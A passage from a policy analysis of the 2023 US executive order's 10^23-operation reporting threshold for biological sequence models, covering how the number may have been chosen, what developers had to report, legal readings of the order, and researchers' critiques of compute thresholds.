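If officials chose 10^26 because it was somewhat higher than the compute used to train the largest existing model, they may have chosen 10^23 in the same way. This is an inference, because Scharre attributed the aim to officials only for the general threshold and left the biological one to Fist. Heim and Koessler come closest to stating that aim for both. After quoting the two thresholds, they write that "these thresholds are designed to capture future models", but they do not cite an official.

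Epoch AI's survey can be used to check the inference against the models of the time. It appeared in January 2024, too late for the drafters to have used it, but most of the models in it were already public when they wrote the order. Epoch AI collected the models from scientific papers, rankings of performance on standard tests and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so the survey would miss any model that a company kept to itself. Its chart of training compute covers 46 of the models, published between 2018 and 2023.

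The survey's leading models took 10^22 or more operations to train. They included ESM2-15B, the ProtBERT and ProtT5 protein models, and Nucleotide Transformer, which was trained on DNA. Over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B had clearly crossed it.

The table compares these models with GPT-4. The last column divides the threshold by each model's training compute, so a value below 1 means the model had exceeded the threshold.

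| Model | Training compute | Threshold | Threshold ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (leaked estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 |
| Lower end of Epoch AI's leading models | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10 |
| ESM2-15B | 9 × 10^22 | 10^23 | 1.1 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 0.17 |

A biological model trained with 2 × 10^22 operations would have been a factor of five below its threshold, as GPT-4 was below the general one. That figure is well within the range of Epoch AI's leading group, so the drafters could have looked at a typical large protein model and applied the same rule. The match is weaker if they looked at the largest American one, ESM2-15B, which was only about 10% below the threshold. Estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two, so ESM2-15B might even have been above it.

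### How long the margin would last

A margin of this kind is temporary, because developers keep training larger models. Epoch AI estimated that the compute for biological models had grown by between 8.7 and 10.4 times a year over the previous six years, depending on whether it left out the smallest 20%, 30% or 40% of models in each year. It left them out because the survey included many very small models, and a single growth curve fitted the whole set badly. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose the cutoff.

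The time it takes growth to use up a margin is

t = log(margin) ÷ log(annual growth)

If training compute grows eightfold a year, models close a twofold gap in four months and a fivefold gap in a little over nine. If it grows tenfold a year, they take about three and a half months and eight and a half months. If the leading models were two to five times below the threshold when Biden signed the order, they would have passed it between February and August 2024 at these rates. ESM3, the first American model known to have crossed it, came out in June 2024.

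Developers faced no obvious barrier to training biological models above the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the stock of known protein sequences was nearly ten times larger than what the largest training runs had used. Companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind regularly used ten or a hundred times more compute on other models than xTrimoPGLM-100B had taken, so they could have crossed the biological threshold whenever they thought it worthwhile.

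On most estimates, the same five-fold margin gave the developers of general models more time. Scharre used a doubling time of ten months for large models, which would make the margin last almost two years. Heim and Koessler estimated growth at four times a year, which would make it last about 14 months. Epoch AI's estimate for language models alone was around ten times a year, which would make it last eight and a half months. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26.

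To give biology labs the 14 months implied by Heim and Koessler's figure, the drafters would have had to set the threshold at 11 to 14 times the training compute of the leading biological model. For ESM2-15B, that means at least 10^24. If the aim was to cover future models but not existing ones, 10^23 achieved it only briefly. That is not necessarily a fault, since the order told Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and officials who wanted to hear about large biological models soon had no reason to allow a long delay.

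### The model that was already above the threshold

xTrimoPGLM-100B, with its 6 × 10^23 operations, is the main obstacle to the idea that officials meant 10^23 to leave every existing model alone. The 1 trillion tokens behind that figure include repeats. The 2024 version of the paper describes a collection of about 940 million distinct proteins with roughly 200 billion amino acids in total, so the model must have gone through the data about five times on average. Even a single pass would have taken 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is still more than the threshold. A factor-of-two error in the full estimate would not matter either, since half of 6 × 10^23 is three times the threshold.

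If the run went at a steady pace, it passed 10^23 operations in mid-February 2023, more than eight months before Biden signed the order. The abstract of the preprint that Chen and colleagues posted in July gives the numbers of parameters and tokens. They said they were still training the model, so its total was probably higher by October.

The largest protein model of 2023 was also roughly in line with the growth trend. It used about 6.7 times as much compute as ESM2-15B, published the year before, which is slightly less than Epoch AI's growth rate would predict. Another model of its size was therefore to be expected. It was still small by the standards of AI in general. Epoch AI compared its scale with that of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released three years earlier.

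The drafters may not have known about the preprint, which was less than four months old and came from outside the United States. American protein researchers, if asked for the largest model in the field, might well have named ESM2-15B. Officials may also have known about the preprint and set it aside because they were deciding what American companies should report. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, an American law that would be little use for getting information from a university in Beijing.

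Epoch AI describes BioMap as a Chinese company, but the preprint gives BioMap Research's address as California and lists the project's leader and several of the Tsinghua researchers there. Some of the people responsible for the model may therefore have been subject to an American reporting duty, which slightly complicates the second explanation. The preprint does not say where the computers were.

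Officials may also have chosen the number because of xTrimoPGLM-100B. An official who learned that a Chinese team had trained a protein model with 6 × 10^23 operations might have wanted to know when an American team did something similar, and 10^23 is the first power of ten below that figure. In Heim and Koessler's terms, the threshold would then have covered models at the frontier and not only those beyond it. This would explain the thin margin over ESM2-15B, but it would also mean that officials applied different reasoning to the two thresholds, for which there is no direct evidence.

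### Why that power of ten

Both thresholds are exact powers of ten, so the drafters probably didn't derive them from a precise estimate of risk. They had only a few realistic choices for biology. The table shows what each choice would have meant for the models in Epoch AI's survey. It also gives the cost of chip time, scaled from the range of $70,000 to $1 million for 10^23 operations.

| Possible threshold | Surveyed models above it | Cost of reaching it in 2023 |
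|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Over a dozen | $7,000 to $100,000 |
| 10^23 | One | $70,000 to $1 million |
| 10^24 | None | $700,000 to $10 million |

The choice of 10^23 makes sense as the lowest round number that exempted nearly everyone in the field at the time. A threshold of 10^22 would have applied to models that university groups and companies were already using, and to any laboratory that could spend a few tens of thousands of dollars on chips. At 10^24, even xTrimoPGLM-100B would have been exempt, and the largest American model could have grown eleven-fold before anyone had to report.

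Someone could also have derived the threshold from the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires "at least tens of billions of parameters". The largest protein models of the period trained on about 1 trillion tokens, and training a model with 20 billion parameters on that much data would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations. This calculation doesn't require knowing the compute used for any particular model, but it is only arithmetic, and the match with the threshold may be a coincidence.

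Only a comparison with the models that existed in 2023 favours 10^23 specifically. Fist's concern about specialised models is a reason to treat biology separately, and Harris's point about sequences is a reason for a lower threshold, but both fit 10^22 or 10^24 just as well. The comparison explains the figure best if the drafters were thinking of American developers. It doesn't explain why they left a much smaller margin over ESM2-15B than over GPT-4, or show whether they knew about xTrimoPGLM-100B.

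These explanations could all be partly true. Officials worried about biological design tools could have decided on a separate, lower threshold for the reasons Fist and Harris gave, then looked at existing models to decide how low to set it. That would explain both the wording of the clause and the number. It would not show that a model trained with 10^23 operations was dangerous, or that one trained with a tenth as many was safe.

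## What developers above the threshold had to report

A company whose biological model took more than 10^23 operations to train would have had to tell the federal government about its training plans, security and safety tests. The order did not restrict what the company could train or release. A company could also have argued from the order's wording that most protein models did not have to be reported, and the agency that collected the reports seems to have started with language models.

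### Training plans, security and model weights

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis" about three subjects.

Under item (A), a company had to report any current or planned activity related to training, developing or producing a covered model. It also had to describe the physical and digital security that protected the "integrity" of the training process against "sophisticated threats". Integrity here means that nobody has tampered with the data, the code or the model. The order does not define "sophisticated threats", but a foreign intelligence service would be an obvious example.

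Item (B) covered the model weights, which are the parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, or train it further for a new purpose, without asking the developer. The company had to report who owned the weights, who possessed them, and how it protected them. The owner and the possessor may be different parties if, for example, a cloud provider stores a model for the firm that made it.

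The requirement to report how model weights are protected suits a company like OpenAI, which keeps its weights secret, better than it suits developers of biological models. Epoch AI found that the code and weights of the vast majority of biological sequence models in its survey were free to download. A developer that intended to publish its weights could have truthfully reported that it would protect them only until publication. Alstott had recommended that the law require developers to guard their models, but section 4.2 only required them to describe the measures they took.

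Item (C) required the company to report how its model performed in red-team tests and what it had done in response to make the model safer or more secure.

### Red-team tests for a protein model

The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write it. Until NIST issued the guidance, a company had to report the results of any testing it had done on four subjects listed in the order, only one of which has much to do with proteins.

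| Subject on the list | Does it make sense for a protein model? |
|---|---|
| Making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons | Partly. The model might help design a harmful protein, but it cannot explain to a beginner how to make or use one. |
| Finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them | No. The model handles amino acids and not computer code. |
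| Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events | Not for the model alone. It could matter if a chatbot operated the protein model and ordered DNA online. |
| Self-replication or propagation | No, if this means an AI system copying itself to other computers, which is the natural reading. |

Even the biological subject suited chatbots better, because it concerned the lowering of the "barrier to entry", a danger Sandbrink attributes to chatbots rather than design tools. A useful test of a protein model might check whether it can redesign a toxin so that DNA screening misses it, or predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity. The wording was loose enough to include such tests if they bore on what a terrorist group could do, but it did not require them.

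Strictly speaking, the order did not require any tests. The interim list covered red-teaming that the company "has conducted", so a developer that had done no testing had no results to report. This gap mattered more for developers of biological models than for the large chatbot companies, which already tested whether their models could help with weapons.

NIST's later work gave developers of protein models little more guidance. A year after the order, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) listed voluntary frameworks for generative AI and for dual-use foundation models among NIST's achievements. But NIST's AI Safety Institute was still asking outsiders how to develop biological models responsibly. Its request, the Federal Register's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*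 (2024), gave examples including protein design tools, software for assembling genomes and tools for designing viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Many of these tools would not have come under the order's biological clause, because they are small or learn from data other than sequences.

The order also gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan and, if funding allowed, build its own tools for evaluating AI models for biological and other threats. Those tools could have let the government check a protein model independently, but section 4.2(a) did not require companies to submit their models for such a check.

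### A power to collect information

The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act. BIS explained in its September 2024 Federal Register notice that the act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The act expressly allows this for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier president had delegated the power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS.

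BIS gave four reasons why the government needed to know about advanced AI. Military suppliers would want to build the models into products such as military vehicles, sensors and cybersecurity software. The models had to work reliably, and they had to withstand cyberattacks. The country also had to prepare for enemies or terrorists who used AI to develop weapons. A large protein model has little to do with the products BIS listed, so the main reason to ask about one under this law is the danger that it could be used to develop weapons.

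Some politicians thought the whole approach improper. At a U.S. House hearing, one member asked what it had to do with defense production, and complained that Congress had never authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies and that companies would have to hand over sensitive test results.

The government may use the act outside wartime, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had surveyed defence-related industries for years. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said that AI reporting would build on that history. But most of those surveys cover subjects such as employment, supply chains and finances. Requiring developers to keep telling the government whether a product could help a terrorist make a biological weapon is quite different from studying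 industrial capacity.

Little is known about the reports, partly because the law also forbids the government from publishing confidential business information they contain unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

Section 4.2 did not give the government the power to block a model's release. In his comments for CNAS, Scharre pointed out that companies did not need approval before releasing a model, and that the order did not address what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate. A developer could have reported an alarming test result and published the model the next day without breaching section 4.2.

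The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports, but it set no deadline for companies to submit them.

### Did a protein model count as a "dual-use foundation model"?

The three subjects in section 4.2(a)(i) all concern "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines in section 3(k), but the thresholds in section 4.2(b) apply to "any model" above the stated compute. This mismatch matters much more for biological models than for chatbots. A general model trained with 10^26 operations would almost certainly be big and broad enough to meet the definition, even if people disagreed about how dangerous it was.

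The definition has five parts. The table applies them to a protein language model with 15 billion parameters, the size of Meta's ESM2-15B.

| Part of the definition | A protein model with 15 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | Doubtful. The data may cover proteins from all forms of life, but they are all proteins. |
| Generally uses self-supervision | Yes. The model learns by predicting letters in unlabelled sequences. |
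| At least tens of billions of parameters | Probably not. The phrase most naturally means 20 billion or more. |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Doubtful. It can do many tasks, but all of them in biology. |
| Performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk | Unknown without testing. |

The last part of the definition gives three examples of serious risk: a model could help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. The words "such as" before these examples leave room for other risks, so a model that helped only experts to design a dangerous virus could qualify. A model with such abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting them.

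On a narrow reading, a company had to report only if its model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model and also exceeded a threshold. The order's structure supports this reading, because section 4.2(a) sets out who must report and on what, and section 4.2(b) adds "technical conditions". BIS seems to have read the order this way, since it wrote in its September 2024 notice that its proposed requirements "are intended to apply to dual-use foundation models that meet technical conditions". But that draft rule left out the biological threshold. It also repeated the order's mismatch between the definition and the threshold, since a training run for "any AI model" above 10^26 operations would have triggered the reporting requirement.

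On a wide reading, developers had to report any biological model above the threshold, even if it wasn't trained on broad data. The order told Commerce to require compliance for "any model" above its two compute thresholds until the department wrote its own conditions. It would also be odd to single out models trained mainly on biological sequences if they had to be trained on broad data too. Epoch AI read the order this way and treated every biological sequence model above 10^23 operations as reportable. Fist's view that the clause was aimed at narrow models also supports this reading.

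The biological clause could still have some effect under the narrow reading. Epoch AI compares protein language models to other foundation models because protein models also learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data and can be adapted to many tasks. If a court accepted such data as "broad", xTrimoPGLM-100B would have met at least four of the five parts, and the argument would have been about how dangerous it was.

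The two passages can also be reconciled. Section 4.2(a)(i) applies to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, so the thresholds could identify models that might meet the definition, and the reports could help officials find out whether they did. This is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as a first filter. However, the list of what to report drops the word "potential", which counts against this reading.

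The model with 15 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 1.1 trillion tokens, only slightly more than ESM2-15B was trained on. Its developer would then owe a full report on the wide reading, but probably nothing on the narrow reading, however long the training went on. Under the narrow reading, a company could therefore probably avoid reporting by keeping its model below 20 billion parameters and training it on more data.

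The wide reading makes better sense of the biological clause, which sets a threshold a thousand times lower specifically for models that are specialised by definition. But it treats the thresholds as a substitute for a definition that the order never sets aside, so a company could reasonably have argued that it did not have to report.

The thresholds also cover a model that "was trained" with enough compute, even though companies had to report plans. Taken literally, this wording would mean that nobody could know a model was reportable until its training run had passed the threshold. The sensible solution is to count the compute the developer expects to use, because the duty on companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a model makes no sense otherwise.

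### Companies and universities

The order required "companies" to report on models. The next clause, on computing clusters, covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". Lawyers usually assume that such a difference between neighbouring clauses is deliberate, which suggests that a university laboratory did not have to report a model.

If so, the longer list of who had to report was in the clause on computing clusters, which was the one least likely to apply to universities. A protein laboratory would not have had a cluster near the reporting limit, but it could have trained a biological model past the threshold on a few hundred chips, and the shorter wording in the clause on models would have excused it from reporting.

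BIS interpreted "company" broadly when it drafted its rule. It defined a company as any "organized group of persons", whether or not it aimed to make a profit, and said that this may include academic institutions and research centres. The Defense Production Act would have allowed that definition, since it lets the government demand information from "any person". But BIS did not publish the definition until September 2024, and then only in a proposed rule. Before then, universities had only the undefined word "companies" in the order to go on, and could fairly argue that it did not cover them.

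### Foreign customers of American cloud providers

Developers often rent their chips, and the order dealt separately with foreign developers who rented them from American firms. According to Fist, American firms had at least 70% of the world cloud computing market. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring these firms to report any foreign customer that trained a large model. The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

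This part of the order had no biological threshold. Until Commerce set its own conditions, it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Fist noted that a foreign developer could avoid a report by using a smaller cluster for longer. A foreign protein developer did not need this workaround. If xTrimoPGLM-100B had been trained on chips rented from an American provider, the provider would not have had to report it, because the model took less than a hundredth of the 10^26 operations.

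The omission meant that an American start-up would have had to report a biological model that a foreign customer could train unnoticed on American chips, which looks strange if the aim was to learn about dangerous biological models. Section 4.2(c) probably left these models out because it relied on the president's emergency economic powers and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, not on the Defense Production Act. It was therefore about models that could help with cyberattacks, and extending it to protein models would have needed a different justification.

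### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models", according to its September notice. The bureau later called this a "pilot survey".

On 29 January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* reported that agencies had completed all the actions due within 90 days. It said developers of "the most powerful AI systems" now had to share safety test results and other vital information with Commerce. It also announced the proposed rule for cloud providers.

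The order told Commerce to require reports, and Commerce did so through a survey that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent to recipients it chose. For another of its industry surveys, BIS tells "identified entities" that they must respond under the Defense Production Act. A protein company that BIS had not identified would have had no survey to fill in, even if its model was above 10^23.

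The available evidence suggests that the January survey did not cover the biological threshold. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, said that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model". She may have been simplifying for the press, but eight months later BIS promised a separate survey of biological models, which would be strange if it had already asked about them.

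If the January survey did leave out biological models, the White House overstated its progress when it said the 90-day work was finished, because the order had given Commerce 90 days to require reports for models above either threshold. Officials may have considered the omission harmless, since no American biological model was known to have crossed 10^23 before ESM3 in June.

There is no public sign that BIS sent out the separate survey. The Department of Commerce said that by October 2024 companies had told it about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. Its summary mentions no report on a biological model. EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3, was in contact with the government about the model, but that is not the same as a report to BIS under section 4.2. BIS could still have received a report on a biological model that stayed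 confidential.

### An example: a protein model of 2 × 10^23 operations

Suppose an American biotech company decided in early 2024 to train a protein language model with 33 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training would take about 2 × 10^23 operations, twice the biological threshold. A cluster of 256 A100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would need about 72 days. Suppose also that BIS adopted the wide reading and sent the company a survey.

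Before training, the company would have had to report the planned run and how it would protect it. A reasonable report would cover the model's size, the expected compute, the dates, where the chips were, and who could change the code or data. The order did not prescribe this level of detail, and BIS would have decided what to ask.

Once the model existed, the company would have had to report who owned the weights, who held copies and how it kept them secure. If it planned to publish the weights, it would have had to say how they were protected until then. It would also have had to report the results of any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, and any steps it had taken to reduce that risk, such as leaving the sequences of dangerous viruses out of the training data. It could have answered that it had done no tests for cyberattacks, tool use or self-replication.

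The company would not have had to report its cluster, because the 256 chips have a combined peak of about 8 × 10^16 operations a second, less than a thousandth of the limit. Section 4.2 also did not list the training data or the model itself among the things to send, although BIS could have asked for more information under the Defense Production Act.

On the narrow reading, the company could have argued that a model trained only on proteins was not a dual-use foundation model. Its case would have been stronger if it had used the same compute to train a 15-billion-parameter model on 2.2 trillion tokens, because that model would probably have fallen short of the size requirement too. The evidence from 2024 suggests that BIS would never have sent the company a survey. In that case, the company could have volunteered a report or trained and published its model without reporting.

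## How biosecurity and AI policy researchers responded in the first year

Most of the researchers who wrote about the biological threshold in its first year were glad that the order dealt with biology, but many doubted that training compute would identify the dangerous models. Some said that the tools they worried about were trained with far fewer than 10^23 operations, while others said that models above the threshold were no more dangerous than those below it.

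In November 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a guide to the order's biological provisions. Its analysts welcomed them as a sign that the White House took biological risk seriously. They also wrote that, because of the lower threshold, models trained on biological data "will have more oversight than more general-purpose systems". This is true in that biological models became reportable at a thousandth of the compute required for general-purpose models. Above the thresholds, however, the duties were the same, and almost no biological model at the time was large enough to be covered.

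CSET focused more on section 4.4 of the order than on the 10^23 threshold, and did not discuss whether that number was right. Section 4.4 told the Department of Homeland Security to find out which types of AI model posed the greatest chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to recommend how to regulate them. It also asked the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biology from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The order therefore set a threshold for biological models before the government had the results of either assessment.

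CSET pointed out that the existing rules on risky pathogen research did not adequately define what level of risk should cause concern. Without a clearer definition, experts would find it hard to say whether any model, large or small, had reached that level.

CSET most welcomed a requirement in Section 4.4 that did not involve compute: federally funded researchers had to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders. Experts had been recommending this safeguard for nearly two decades. CSET noted that the requirement would not stop someone who worked alone and without federal money.

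### Design tools far below the threshold

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) made the first detailed case against using compute to regulate these tools. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues wrote it for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and finished it soon after the order came out.

Their main example was RoseTTAFold, a popular, freely available model that predicts how a protein folds. It has only 130 million parameters, and its developers trained it for four weeks on eight V100 chips, the generation before the A100. Moulange and colleagues assumed the chips ran throughout at 62% of their peak 16-bit speed, and calculated that training took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations. At Google Cloud's price of about $1,267 a month for each V100, training would have cost about $10,000.

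The gap between this model and the biological threshold is

10^23 ÷ (3.7 × 10^20) ≈ 270

The paper describes the gap as three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000, but 10^23 operations is 270 times the estimated compute used to train RoseTTAFold. It also calls 10^23 a "parameter threshold", although the order counts operations. Neither error affects the argument, since the model would still be far below the threshold even if the estimate were several times too low.

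Moulange and colleagues concluded that controlling compute was "an impractical choice" for reducing the misuse of design tools. Compute controls can work for a model like GPT-4, which reportedly cost about $63 million to train, because only a few companies can buy or rent the chips needed and a government can keep track of them, but it cannot keep track of everyone who rents eight chips. Lowering the threshold enough to include RoseTTAFold would not help much either, since a single A100 at 40% of its peak speed reaches 10^20 operations in about nine days.

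The paper also described practical problems with any regulation of these tools. Their developers are mostly university laboratories and start-ups in many countries. A regulator would have to track far more developers than the seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House, and some developers could move to a country with looser rules. Few developers could afford the security of a large technology company. Most also publish their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards. The paper compared this to the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter a user can switch off by deleting one line of code.

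Moulange and colleagues listed 25 other measures and considered seven especially promising:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- a way to report vulnerabilities
- controlled access to models
- checks on customers' identities
- screening of DNA orders
- better security for laboratory equipment
- shared infrastructure for distributing models

None of the seven depends on how much compute a model used. The authors also wanted a precise definition of a "biological design tool of concern". They took the idea from US policy on pathogen research, which lists "experiments of concern", such as changing which species a pathogen can infect. Such a definition would be based on what a tool can do, so someone would have to examine each tool to apply it.

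These are good reasons not to make compute the main way of controlling design tools, but they are weaker objections to the order. The order did not limit access to chips, and a reporting requirement can reasonably apply only to the largest models if it isn't meant to cover every risk. Officials could reasonably want early notice of a biological model much bigger than any before it, because nobody would know what it could do, and rely on other measures for other risks. RoseTTAFold had been public since 2021, so the government could study it without a report from its developers.

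This reply works only if larger biological models are more likely to have dangerous new abilities, and there was little evidence that they were. It also does not address who would misuse the models. Moulange and colleagues expected the danger to come first from skilled and well-funded groups, such as state weapons programmes, and a foreign programme would not send reports to the Commerce Department.

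### Biology as a minority of the training data

In January 2024, Epoch AI pointed out a gap between the two thresholds. The lower one applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so it would not cover a model trained on a very large number of sequences if most of its data was something else.

Epoch AI gave the example of a general model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold. A model of that size typically trains on around 10 trillion tokens. The roughly 7 billion known protein sequences come to about 1.4 trillion tokens, so even if the developer included all of them, they would make up only about 14% of the data. The model would be below the general threshold, and the biological threshold would not apply to it.

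Each token takes about the same number of operations to process, so about 14% of the model's training compute would go to proteins. The table compares the model with xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest protein model of 2023.

| | xTrimoPGLM-100B | Epoch AI's hypothetical general model |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 6 × 10^23 | 10^25 |
| Share of data that is biological | All | About 14% |
| Operations on biological data | 6 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
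| Above the threshold that applies to it? | Yes | No |

The general model would perform more than twice as many operations on proteins as xTrimoPGLM-100B, and 14 times as many as the biological threshold. Epoch AI thought such models "may match or exceed" the abilities of smaller, purely biological ones. This is plausible but uncertain, because a model that also has to learn language may learn less from each protein sequence than a specialised one.

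Galactica-120B, the science model described earlier, probably already fell into this gap. Epoch AI's other example, Llama-molinst-protein-7b, is less convincing. It is a version of Meta's Llama language model fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations, more than Meta used for the original Llama, so this one would probably have fallen below the threshold even if all its data had been biological.

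Using the gap on purpose would have been expensive. A developer who wanted to use 10^23 operations on proteins and keep them in the minority would have needed more than 10^23 operations for other data, at least doubling the cost of the chips. Developers of general models were more likely to end up in the gap by accident, as they added scientific data to models they were already training.

Epoch AI asked for clearer rules but did not propose wording. The Commerce Department could have counted only the operations a model spent on biological sequences, regardless of its other training data. Under that rule, a general model trained with 10^25 operations would have become reportable if more than 1% of them were spent on sequences. The rule would have been harder to check, though, because a cloud provider can count a customer's operations but cannot tell from that count how many were spent on sequences.

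### Was 10^23 too low?

The most sweeping criticism came in July 2024, when Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She complained that none of the policies with compute thresholds had justified their numbers. She thought a threshold should reflect scientific agreement about the scale at which a particular risk appears.

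No such agreement existed, and Hooker doubted that one would soon. Researchers can often predict how a model's error will fall with more training, but they are much worse at predicting when the model will be able to do a particular task. The tests of xTrimoPGLM had shown the same problem in biology. Hooker also showed that the best small language models were overtaking much larger ones because developers had better data and training methods.

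Hooker accepted that different kinds of model need different amounts of compute, so a single threshold would apply unfairly to some. But with separate thresholds, the government would have to get several numbers right instead of one. The order's biological threshold was the only separate threshold so far, and Hooker thought it "may have been set too low", because several models had passed it without clearly being riskier than earlier ones.

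She was partly wrong about those models. She wrote that models like xTrimoPGLM had passed the threshold since the government set it, but xTrimoPGLM-100B passed it months before the order. "Several" was also an exaggeration. Halstead, writing later in 2024, knew of only three public models above 10^23, and one of them, Galactica, was trained mostly on text.

Hooker's main point, that these models did not seem more dangerous than their predecessors, fits the modest improvement from ESM2-15B to xTrimoPGLM-100B. But she did not report any tests of whether either model could help someone make a weapon, and according to Halstead, nobody had yet published a risk assessment of biological tools. The evidence therefore did not show whether the larger models were dangerous.

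Hooker's objection seems to contradict Moulange and colleagues' complaint that nearly all design tools were far below the threshold. Both could be right if compute is a poor predictor of danger in biology. In that case no threshold would work well, because a lower one would cover more harmless models and a higher one would miss even more of the tools that worried biosecurity researchers.

Hooker also repeated Epoch AI's point about mixed data and presented it as a loophole that a developer could exploit by keeping biological data below half of the total. She added that better rules for counting training compute would not account for data that users give a model after training. Some language models could by then take in 2 million tokens at once, enough for about 10,000 proteins of average length at one token per amino acid. Someone could therefore supply sensitive biological data along with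 a question, and none of it would count towards either threshold.

Hooker cites an estimate that some other improvements made after training help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. If this also held for biological models, one trained with 10^22 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23. But the estimate comes from work on language models and may not apply to protein models.

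She proposed replacing fixed numbers with a moving threshold. Regulators would score models on several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5% to 10% each year. They could rank biological models separately from general ones. The top 5% to 10% of the 46 models in Epoch AI's chart of training compute would be two to five models.

A moving threshold would not go out of date as quickly as 10^23 did, and it would always include some models that people were already using. But to rank models, the government would have to collect information about all of them, including the small academic ones that the order did not cover. Developers would also not know before training whether they would have to report, since that would depend on what everyone else trained that year.

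### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker in August 2024 that her essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They saw a threshold as a first filter that regulators could use to pick out models that might be dangerous, without having to be sure that they were.

Other regulators use simple numbers in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a set level, and goes into more detail only if it has. The European Union requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society. That number helps regulators decide which platforms to examine, although reaching it does not in itself make a platform harmful.

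This answers part of Hooker's criticism. The threshold could be useful even if a model just above 10^23 was no more dangerous than one just below it, as long as models above the line were more likely to deserve attention and reporting was a small burden compared with what the government might learn. But this doesn't answer her complaint that officials had never said which risks they were looking for. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether the threshold picks out the right models.

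Heim and Koessler thought the order used its thresholds well. The order gave the government information, and they expected it to also put pressure on companies, because a developer that has to describe its security and test results will want something respectable to report. They added that a company should be able to relax its security if it could show that its model was safe.

The leading defenders of compute thresholds supported the order's general approach but did not argue for 10^23, because they had doubts about biology. They set two conditions for a threshold in any specialised field: compute has to predict risk in that field, and the number of developers above the threshold has to be manageable. In biology, research on the first condition was lacking, and they thought the second would be hard to meet because a threshold low enough to catch specialised biological tools would apply to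 a great many laboratories.

Researchers also explained why it would be hard to keep any threshold up to date. Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But better methods and cheaper chips also let smaller organisations train models above it, which is a reason to raise it. This second problem was more immediate at 10^23 operations than at 10^26, which smaller organisations were still some way from reaching.

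Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to consider changing the threshold at least every couple of months. Like Hooker, they discussed thresholds that adjust automatically, such as one that stays at a tenth of the training compute of the largest model. For biological models in 2023, this would have been 6 × 10^22 operations, low enough to include ESM2-15B, the largest American protein model. They still wanted officials to be able to adjust such a threshold as they learned more about which models were risky.

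### Tests, training data and DNA orders

Halstead worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), as Heim and Koessler did, but wrote in a personal capacity. He expected compute to be a worse guide to risk in biology than in language models because the uses of biological tools vary much more. Two biological tools trained with the same compute might do quite different jobs, and only one of them might help someone design a virus.

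He also warned against pushing companies towards red-teaming, an effect of the order that Heim and Koessler welcomed. Testers who red-team a chatbot mostly check whether it gives beginners information that experts already have, but testers of a biological tool may need to find out whether it can produce something new, such as the design of a deadlier virus. If it can, the test has created the design, and confirming that the design works could mean making the virus, which would be expensive and very dangerous.

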